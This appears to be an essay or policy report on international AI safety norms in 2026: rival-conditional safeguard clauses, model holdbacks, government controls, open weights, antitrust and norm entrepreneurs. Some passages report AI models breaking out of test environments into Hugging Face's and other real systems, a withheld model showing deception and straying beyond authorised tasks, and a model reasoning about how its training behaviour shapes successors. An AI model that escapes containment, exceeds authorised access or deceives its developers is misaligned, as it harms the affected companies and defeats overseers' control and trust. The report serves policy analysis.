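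Google's clause is the least specific about process. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the framework does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer welcomes other changes, including stronger security against insiders and new thresholds that prompt action before a risk becomes severe. Google's framework therefore became stricter in some respects in the same months that Anthropic dropped its pause.

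### From a rival's release to a lower requirement

The clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's model adds to the risk that exists anyway. If R stands for the yearly chance of a catastrophe,

marginal risk = R with the model − R without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a major biological attack is 1 per cent a year. A company has a model that could help an amateur make a known weapon. The model would raise the chance to 1.1 per cent with strong filters and to 3 per cent with weak ones. Weak filters would add 2 percentage points to the annual risk, so the company requires strong ones.

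A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no filters, and the chance of an attack rises to 4 per cent. Anyone planning an attack can now use the rival's model, so hardly anyone needs the company's. Releasing the company's model with weak filters would raise the chance only from 4 to 4.1 per cent. The marginal risk of releasing it has fallen from 2 percentage points to 0.1, although an attack is four times as likely as before.

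Google could count the low marginal risk in favour of releasing with weak filters under its clause. OpenAI could do the same under its own clause if it judged 0.1 points not to be a meaningful increase and announced the change, since weak filters are still more protective than none. Anthropic would keep the strong filters under its policy, because it has promised to maintain its protections against known biological weapons whatever others do. It could still go ahead with a more advanced model that fell short of its recommendations for the industry.

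The lower standard can also persist after the rival model that prompted it is gone. Suppose the rival hosted its model without releasing the weights, then withdrew it after two other companies had weakened their filters. The chance of an attack might then be 3.1 per cent with both companies' models on the market, 3 per cent with either one alone and 1 per cent with neither. Each company could truthfully say that its own model added only 0.1 percentage points, although the two together added 2.1. Neither would have to restore its filters unless it considered their combined effect.

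### Whether the clauses protect the norm

The clauses have a reasonable defence. Strong filters on one model achieve little once people can download an equivalent model without filters, and a company that promised never to adapt might lose its customers to less careful competitors. Stating the conditions openly is also more honest than making an absolute promise that the company would quietly break. OpenAI and Anthropic both add procedures that make the exception harder to use.

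Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards after a rival does so resemble the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which let states retaliate with gas if they were attacked with it. Retaliation with gas at least harmed the violator, whereas lowering safeguards harms the public and leaves the rival unaffected. In Axelrod's terms, the developer answers a defection with another defection instead of a punishment. The clauses also make it public that one rival's defection can be enough to change a company's behaviour, which would amount to a threshold of one in Granovetter's model.

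An AI company's standards can also fall without pressure from rivals. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX. They argue that in each case warning signs built up over a long period and gradually came to seem acceptable. NASA's engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and every safe landing made the next launch easier to approve. An AI company that writes, tests and interprets its own thresholds could drift in the same way, even if it completed every safety process. However, all three cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster.

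### Models that companies held back

In 2026, companies also showed restraint at their own expense. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, instead of offering it to the general public.

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber security test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also reports that OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally capable at hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this and gave Astra the company's first "Critical" rating, which requires stronger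 safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, so a norm that covered only releases would not have prevented it. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve the earlier model, since customers do not want one that behaves this way, but no law required it to, and rivals could have exploited the decision.

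Both companies have also given outside assessors access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors and set out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, although the companies chose the assessors and could end the arrangements.

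On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. OpenAI had called its handling of GPT-2 "responsible disclosure" in 2019, and the term fits this case much better. Newer encryption standards are unaffected, and the delay gives people time to adopt them. Withholding research findings is easier than withholding a product that earns money, and it protects the public only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses.

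None of these cases tested the clauses about rivals. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own faults, and at the time no competitor had published an equally capable model without safeguards. The cases show that companies still act on some of their thresholds, but not that they would keep doing so after a rival ignored its thresholds.

### When governments decide

In June 2026 the US government began to influence releases directly. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and asks their developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It does not explain what officials should test during that period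 or give the government's AI testing centre a clear role. The centre already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic had only just publicly released one of them, Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. It restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the United States now had a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

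The US government was imposing some limits on AI while also pushing companies to drop others and punishing those that refused. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

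The European Union works through published rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which developers of the most capable models provide a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code. xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken out of test environments.

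### Whether compulsion strengthens the norm

Law can strengthen a norm by defining violations and making someone responsible for responding to them. California's Senate Bill 53 does this for safety frameworks by requiring large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with one. New York has passed a similar law. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's original policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks and giving legislators the idea. This looks like Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, with a practice spreading from one early adopter to its peers and then into law. Developers covered by the California law now have the same duty whether or not they signed at Seoul.

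But the laws mostly require a company to have a framework and follow it, leaving much of the content to the company. This gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal obligations in documents separate from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the requirements of California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026), while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. The separation lets a company keep a voluntary promise stricter than the law without being sued over it, and weaken that promise without breaking the law. Google DeepMind has kept a single framework, an approach that the reviewer from the Centre for the Governance of AI tentatively prefers.

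Secret government decisions are more likely to replace a norm than to strengthen it. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models, other developers learned that the government could stop a release, but not which abilities or missing safeguards had made this one unacceptable. Developers can obey such orders without sharing a standard, so if a later administration stopped issuing them, little restraint might remain. The European rules are public and other countries can copy them, so they are more likely to create expectations that outlast a particular government.

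### Weights that anyone can download

Governments can make a company switch off a model it hosts, but they cannot recall published weights. Developers on three continents kept publishing weights in late 2026. Paris-based Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, and the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed models.

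These developers differ in how well they test for severe risks. Amazon has a framework with danger thresholds and conditions for halting a release. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks, against 85 per cent for a leading closed model, so Amazon can argue that Ergo adds little to existing dangers. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which all publish open-weight models, an F for risk assessment. The panel's evidence ends in June 2026, before the autumn releases. Outside groups do some of the testing that developers leave undone. In October the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training will shape future models.

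Chinese law requires more of these companies than their published frameworks suggest, but its requirements mostly concern content. Providers of AI services must remove unlawful content, retrain the model where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. These rules do little to stop someone abroad from running a downloaded model. A non-binding national framework also encourages companies to share information about vulnerabilities and severe risks. Reviewers for the index objected that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek leave the largest dangers entirely to the government, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity".

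DeepSeek had also joined the domestic pledge of December 2024 to test for severe threats, but a year and a half later it still had not published a safety framework. Z.ai had promised one at Seoul and had not delivered it either, though it answered the institute's survey and had some procedures for responding to incidents. The French company Mistral had no better record, so Chinese politics alone cannot explain the gap. Companies that compete by giving away their models have a commercial reason to resist a norm against publishing weights, wherever they are based.

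Such releases could also trigger the clauses about rivals. If an open-weight model passed a danger threshold, OpenAI and Google could each cite it as a reason to relax their own safeguards. The norm for closed models therefore depends partly on developers that have never accepted it.

### The antitrust obstacle

An obvious remedy is for developers to agree on a common minimum standard. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms outsiders could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development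 through joint action by the laboratories and government measures, with details to follow.

Competition law makes joint action by AI companies risky. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may independently make the same choice, and executives may ask the government for regulation, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies reached an agreement, not just that their leaders made similar statements.

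A good motive may not protect a proven agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could answer that a shared safety test differs from a ban on price competition, and American courts often permit industry standards. An agreement to delay every new model would be much harder to defend, because it would directly reduce what customers can buy.

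Antitrust law also discourages companies from punishing one another for releasing dangerous models. If several developers together refused to supply or work with a company that had released one, that company could sue them for organising a boycott. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance might be enough to allow shared tests and warnings about incidents, but a joint pause would probably need a law or a government order.

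### How strong the norm is

The Seoul promises contained several expectations, and they have fared differently.

| Sign of strength | Assess severe risks and publish a policy | Hold back a model until its safeguards are adequate | Do not publish dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated acceptance | High among large Western developers | Conditional, with exceptions for what rivals do | Still no agreed rule |
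| Compliance | Twelve of twenty signatories by December 2025, with some late reports | Several delays and restrictions in 2026 | Hard to judge, as nobody has agreed which weights are too dangerous |
| Implementation in law and practice | Laws in California, New York and the EU | Company thresholds, outside assessors and US export controls | A few company frameworks |
| Reaction of others to violations | Criticism and poor grades, with EU fines now possible | Intervention by the US government, little by other companies | Almost none |

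The expectation that developers assess severe risks and publish a policy has strengthened since 2024 and will probably last, because it no longer depends on developers' goodwill. It is also the least demanding norm, since a company can publish a policy and still release whatever it likes.

The evidence on the norm of holding models back is mixed. In 2026, companies made more costly decisions to delay or restrict models than in any earlier year, but Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Both changes make sense if models have become more dangerous and competition has become harder. A developer that sees its own model break into another company's computers has strong reasons to wait, whatever its framework requires, but fewer once someone else has released a model with the same abilities.

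OpenAI judged Astra's hacking abilities critical in September 2026. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, one of them will probably match Astra in 2027, and its developer may have no safety framework. OpenAI and Google could then lower their safeguards against hacking under clauses already in their own frameworks. The EU's powers and American export controls might prevent that, but neither could recall the open model's weights after release.

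## Who could promote AI norms and who resists them, December 2026

The leading AI developers now make some of their safety promises conditional on what rivals do, so norms on releasing models probably need advocates outside the industry. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But norm entrepreneurs usually have to keep persuading people for years, which takes much more commitment than giving a speech.

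To judge who might succeed, it helps to ask whether an actor can reach the people who decide, whether those people believe it, whether it will still be working on the subject in ten years, and whether it has an interest in the outcome. In the landmine campaign, surgeons were credible because they had treated the victims, Canada's foreign minister could invite governments to sign a treaty, and the charities were still monitoring the treaty decades later. An interest in the outcome keeps an actor involved but gives others a reason to distrust it.

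### Small and medium-sized states

Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That initiative was probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had issued earlier. A Finnish minister said afterwards that the summit had heeded their call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

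Small states have good access to decisions at the UN, where Barbados has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States, and their diplomats often chair talks. Few of them have a leading AI developer to protect, which gives them some credibility but also means they have little to give up. Canada set an example by destroying its own landmines before it asked others to sign the mine treaty, but Barbados has no frontier model to hold back. Finland has a different problem. It left the mine treaty in January 2026, so critics can ask why others should accept limits on a technology they value.

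Most of these states also want more AI. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that groups of neighbouring countries share GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. The main weakness of small states is that they struggle to stay involved. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still make the decisive choices in international work on AI, but that only a few take part actively and continuously.

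### The Secretary-General and the scientific panel

In Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines and testing methods for frontier systems. He also wanted AI companies to be held accountable in the same way as makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

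The UN secretary-general can get a hearing from any government and has no AI industry to defend, but has no vote and cannot compel anyone to act. António Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Governments are about to miss the 2026 deadline he set in 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025 will outlast Guterres's term, though perhaps not by much. They are a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The dialogue's mandate covers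 only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's lasts three years.

Before the Geneva session, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries obtain the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

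One likely reason is that the technology is unequally distributed among countries. The scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. Still, a government that ranks capacity first may also want safety rules.

Norm entrepreneurs could propose an exchange like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed its members to negotiate on disarmament. An AI agreement could similarly offer computing power and training to governments that accept common safety tests. This would be difficult because American and Chinese companies would have to supply most of the computing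 power, and their governments would have to approve.

The panel could supply evidence for AI norms, as the surgeons did for the landmine campaign. Its first report warned of catastrophic harm from AI, whether caused by the technology alone or by people misusing it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Someone else therefore has to turn the panel's findings into a demand, as the Red Cross and the charities did with the surgeons' records. The report also says that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, a problem the surgeons did not have.

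### Scientists and the call for red lines

Bengio and Ressa had made such a demand themselves before they joined the panel, by supporting the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A group of scientists, politicians and campaigners launched it on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly. Red lines are things that nobody may do with AI, or let AI do, under any circumstances. Its supporters asked governments to agree on some red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that they were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

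The call now lists more than 300 prominent supporters and more than 90 organisations. The supporters include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed it, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*.

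With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments had not agreed on any such red lines or begun to negotiate them. The phrase did spread, and the call may have contributed to this, but Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. At the July dialogue, Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also asked for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

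The fifteen-month deadline for governments was ambitious but had a precedent. The landmine treaty opened for signature fourteen months after Lloyd Axworthy proposed a date for it. But Axworthy was a foreign minister who could offer a venue, and Austria had a draft ready within weeks. No government did the same for the red lines.

The call also left governments to decide what the red lines should be, which made it easier to sign but harder to negotiate. Some of its supporters mainly fear losing control of very capable systems, while human rights groups often mean something else by red lines. GPD (2026), a digital rights organisation, lists mass surveillance by face or fingerprint, social scoring, predictive policing and "AI systems built to manipulate or exploit". According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants in a session on red lines at a meeting of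 180 specialists in Geneva on 8 July did not want to wait for scientific consensus before acting, but still stressed the need for a shared understanding of what a red line is. The landmine campaigners had avoided this kind of difficulty by naming a single weapon.

Scientists generally have good access to governments, and many people trust them. Some have an interest in the outcome because they work for AI companies or own shares in them. Scientists who organise can keep working on a subject for a long time. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War founded the Pugwash conferences in 1957 and discussed nuclear weapons there for decades, including when their governments barely spoke.

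### Campaign groups and churches

The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, is among the most active campaign groups. After the September speeches at the UN, its president welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Like the landmine campaign's yearly reports, the institute's grades publicise who is falling short.

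The main weakness of campaign groups is their limited access. They speak at UN meetings only if governments let them, and states excluded many outside organisations from the cyber talks. Participants in the Geneva meeting also complained of "symbolic inclusion", because nobody could tell how their contributions had affected the UN dialogue. Campaigners don't usually profit from the rules they propose, but they need donors to see the danger as urgent, which gives sceptics a reason to discount their warnings.

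Churches can sustain a campaign for AI norms longer than any other group that might promote them. In February 2020 a Vatican academy launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed at once. In 2024 Pope Francis told the G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and a month later leaders of several other religions joined the Rome Call in Hiroshima. Few campaigners can address G7 leaders in person, and churches have members in countries where independent campaign groups can't work.

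The Rome Call's principles, which include transparency, inclusion and impartiality, are general and don't oblige a signatory to hold back a product. Churches are more likely to help promote a simple moral rule, such as one against weapons that kill without a human decision, than to help decide when a model is too dangerous to release. The Vatican also has no diplomatic relations with China.

### AI companies

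AI companies have better access to decision-makers than most governments do. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to lunch with the G7 leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. In July a new commission on AI, convened with the UN's telecommunications agency, brought together heads of state and executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

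Companies also know the technology best and can delay a model immediately, while a treaty takes years. Their release promises and safety frameworks, which several laws now require, are the most successful effort so far to establish an AI norm.

But companies can profit from the rules they propose in several ways. Safety rules often cost every developer about the same, whatever its size. A hypothetical compulsory testing programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company with $10 billion, but 20 per cent from a start-up with $100 million, which might put it out of business. A rule can also forbid something that only a company's competitors do. If a company sells access to its models and never publishes their weights, a ban on publishing dangerous weights doesn't restrict it, but does remove free alternatives to its products. And a company may propose a mild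 rule to prevent a stricter one.

The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted shops closed on Sundays to stop people drinking, and illegal sellers of alcohol wanted the same law because it removed their competition. He argued that rules often pass when one group supplies the moral argument and another does the lobbying.

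A rule can be good even if its supporters stand to gain from it. American chemical companies campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention partly to protect their trade, and the treaty was still worth having. It is better to ask what a proposed rule would require its proposer to give up, and whether people with nothing to gain also want it. A developer that keeps its model weights private would give up little under a ban on publishing dangerous weights, but some independent researchers want such a ban too.

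### What Anthropic paid for two limits

The clearest case of a company giving something up for a norm is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop these limits. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic later went to court.

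Trump's June memorandum made this treatment general policy by ordering an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. In Axelrod's game, players maintain a norm by making defectors lose points. Here, a government penalised the company that upheld a limit, and a competitor gained the business. Other companies considering similar limits now know they could lose all their federal contracts.

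The government has a serious argument that elected leaders, courts and the laws of war should decide how armed forces use their equipment, and that a supplier answering to its shareholders is not an obvious substitute. A company with the power to refuse on good grounds could also abuse it. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

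The dispute made Anthropic more credible as a norm entrepreneur, because it kept to a rule at its own expense. It probably also gained some goodwill among customers and staff, so its net loss is hard to calculate. The norm may have partly survived, since OpenAI said that its own agreement contained similar limits. But OpenAI also accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful purposes, and whether the limits hold depends on who interprets them.

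### The United States and China

The United States and China are critical states for almost any AI norm, because their companies build the most capable models. In the summer of 2026 each gathered supporters for its own approach.

| | World AI Cooperation Organization | Joint statement on AI opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | China, which proposed it in July 2025 | The United States, at a Washington summit in June 2026 |
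| Support | 29 countries | The United States and 34 others |
| Form | Agreement to set up an organisation, probably based in Shanghai | Joint statement |
| Main message | China will help other countries build their own AI capacity | Governments should favour growth |
| Weakness | No Western and few African participants | No public plan for the wider initiative behind it |

The figures come from Tanner and colleagues, who also summarise a discussion among specialists in July. Some speakers thought the Chinese organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had done more for other countries by giving away open-source models. Several participants doubted that the American initiative, which mainly concerns supplies of chips and minerals, had much to offer either. Many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models after the US government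 forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model that June.

The 29 countries make up 15 per cent of the UN's members and the 35 make up 18 per cent, so neither group is close to a third. The bigger problem is that both efforts promote the use of AI, and neither is reported to forbid any harmful use. Because China shares open models freely, it also has a reason to oppose a norm against publishing model weights.

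Direct talks between the two governments have gone further. During President Xi's visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not agree on what to call the technology. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

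US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China would also compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the first regular contact between the two countries on release practice. But neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what happens after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. The channel may do little if neither government is obliged to use it or respond to warnings.

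Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved when armed forces use AI, but he described the agreement in two ways: people should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, or no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would apply to a single drone choosing a target, while the second would let drones choose thousands of targets once a general had started the operation. Both governments are developing such drones, so the second version is more likely to last.

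Bilateral agreements like these can be reached quickly, and they include the states that matter most. The Xi–Obama agreement of 2015 had the same advantages, but China's restraint ended within about three years, after relations had soured. American policy also tends to change with the president.

### Which strengths go together

| Candidate | Access | Credibility | Staying power | Interest in the outcome |
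|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized states | Good at the UN | Fairly high, but little to give up | Varies with governments and staff | Want more access to AI |
| UN Secretary-General | Very good, without power to decide | Fairly high | New holder in January 2027 | A larger role for the UN |
| Scientific panel | Good through the UN | High if it stays independent | Three-year mandate | Little as a body |
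| Scientists | Good | High, though they disagree | Good if organised | Some work for AI companies |
| Campaign groups | Depends on governments | Mixed | Depends on donors | Mostly moral |
| Churches | Good in many countries | High on morals, lower on technology | Very high | Mostly moral |
| AI companies | Very good | High on technology, low on motives | Weak under competition | Very large |
| United States and China | They decide | Low with each other | Changes with leaders and relations | Very large |

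No candidate does well on all four questions, and those with the best access tend to have the most at stake. The landmine campaign dealt with this by combining charities, surgeons and a few governments. An AI coalition could do the same, with the panel supplying evidence, companies supplying tests, campaigners monitoring compliance and a medium-sized state hosting the talks. It would still have to persuade the US and Chinese governments, whose support the landmine campaign did not need.

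### How norm antipreneurs work

Alan Bloomfield argued in 2016 that norm antipreneurs, who resist new norms, usually begin with an advantage. Norm entrepreneurs have to show that a change is necessary and get others to agree to it, while antipreneurs only have to prevent agreement. Between the two, Bloomfield places actors who accept part of a new norm and resist the rest, or who promote a rival one.

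The United States is the most important antipreneur (an actor that resists a new norm) on global AI rules. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Calling safety rules "globalist" presents them as a loss of national independence. Campaigners against landmines did the reverse when they presented a national security question as one about injured civilians.

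Antipreneurs also use procedure, as Russia and the United States did with the consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons. A milder method is to send a junior delegation. Other countries sent more than 60 ministers in total to the July dialogue, while a White House adviser spoke for the United States and emphasised adoption and economic growth. Antipreneurs can also offer a weaker text, since governments that have just signed a statement on opportunity can tell voters they are already cooperating on AI. A harsher method, as in the June memorandum, is to penalise those who act on a norm.

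Antipreneurs, the actors who resist a new norm, may be right to do so. A careful government could oppose a global AI rule because adopting it too early could protect today's largest companies or give censors a new tool. The same actor can also promote one norm while resisting another. The United States opposes UN rules on AI, but it told China that people should control major military operations, and it used export controls to stop a release at home. Meta resisted limits on publishing model weights while promoting a norm of openness.

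AI antipreneurs benefit more from stalled talks than the defenders of landmines did, because landmines changed little during the delay. While talks on AI stall, companies release new models, armies adopt them and customers come to depend on them, so the status quo that antipreneurs defend moves further from the proposed norm.

### Whether too many declarations weaken norms

Norm entrepreneurs may also harm their own cause. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi argues that international bodies have issued so many principles and declarations on AI that each new one has less effect. He compares issuing more declarations without more enforcement to printing more money without producing more goods. Unlike the boy in the fable, Floridi's shepherd gives true warnings, but people have learned that nobody will act on them.

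He describes a process with three parts. Audiences tire of hearing that each summit is historic. They then lose trust in the bodies that hold the summits. Meanwhile, companies and governments sign everything because signing requires nothing of them and refusing looks bad, but they change little. Vulnerable people may end up worse off than if there had been no declaration, because the appearance of protection reduces the pressure for real rules. Powerful actors may encourage this, since many weak and overlapping bodies let them choose the most lenient one.

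Floridi does not object to all voluntary texts. He distinguishes those that lead step by step to binding law from those that replace it, and gives four signs of the useful kind:

- it has an end date or a planned review;
- it presents itself as preparation for a binding agreement, with a timetable;
- it gives specific duties to actors it identifies;
- it requires some monitoring or reporting.

He judges from these signs that the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi are substitutes for law. Twenty-eight governments signed the first, in November 2023, and 88 countries and organisations adopted the last, in February 2026, but none of the texts is binding.

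Floridi also says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The landmine campaign is one such case, because governments twice declared support for a ban before they signed a treaty. The first declaration had no deadline until Axworthy supplied one, so a text that lacks one of Floridi's signs can still lead to law if someone adds what is missing. A smaller example from AI is the set of promises companies made at Seoul, separately from the governments' declaration. These promises named the companies, set a date and required them to publish safety frameworks. California, New York and the EU have since written similar duties into law.

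The UN's cyber norms fit his argument better. Governments have repeatedly reaffirmed them since 2015, while several major powers have continued to prepare attacks on each other's infrastructure.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because governments that cannot agree on binding rules tend to issue declarations instead. Disagreement alone could produce both the many declarations and the lack of law. The presence of 163 delegations in Geneva does not settle whether governments are tired of the subject, since Floridi would expect them to attend meetings that commit them to nothing. He also has a stake in the argument, which he acknowledges. He led AI4People, which he credits with preparing the way for the EU's AI Act, and sat on several of the company advisory bodies he now calls failures.

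His four signs are useful even if his theory of inflation is wrong. The red lines call had a deadline and asked for enforcement, but it came from private citizens, who could not bind anyone. Guterres's proposed framework has a timetable and would include oversight. No group of governments has yet taken it up for negotiation.

### Policies that spread without a champion

Norms may not need champions to spread. More than 60 countries, including over two dozen in the developing world, have published national AI policies since 2016. *The Missing Norm Champions* (2026), a conference paper, argues that this happened without any push from international organisations, although theories of international relations often expect policies to spread because champions from richer countries promote them.

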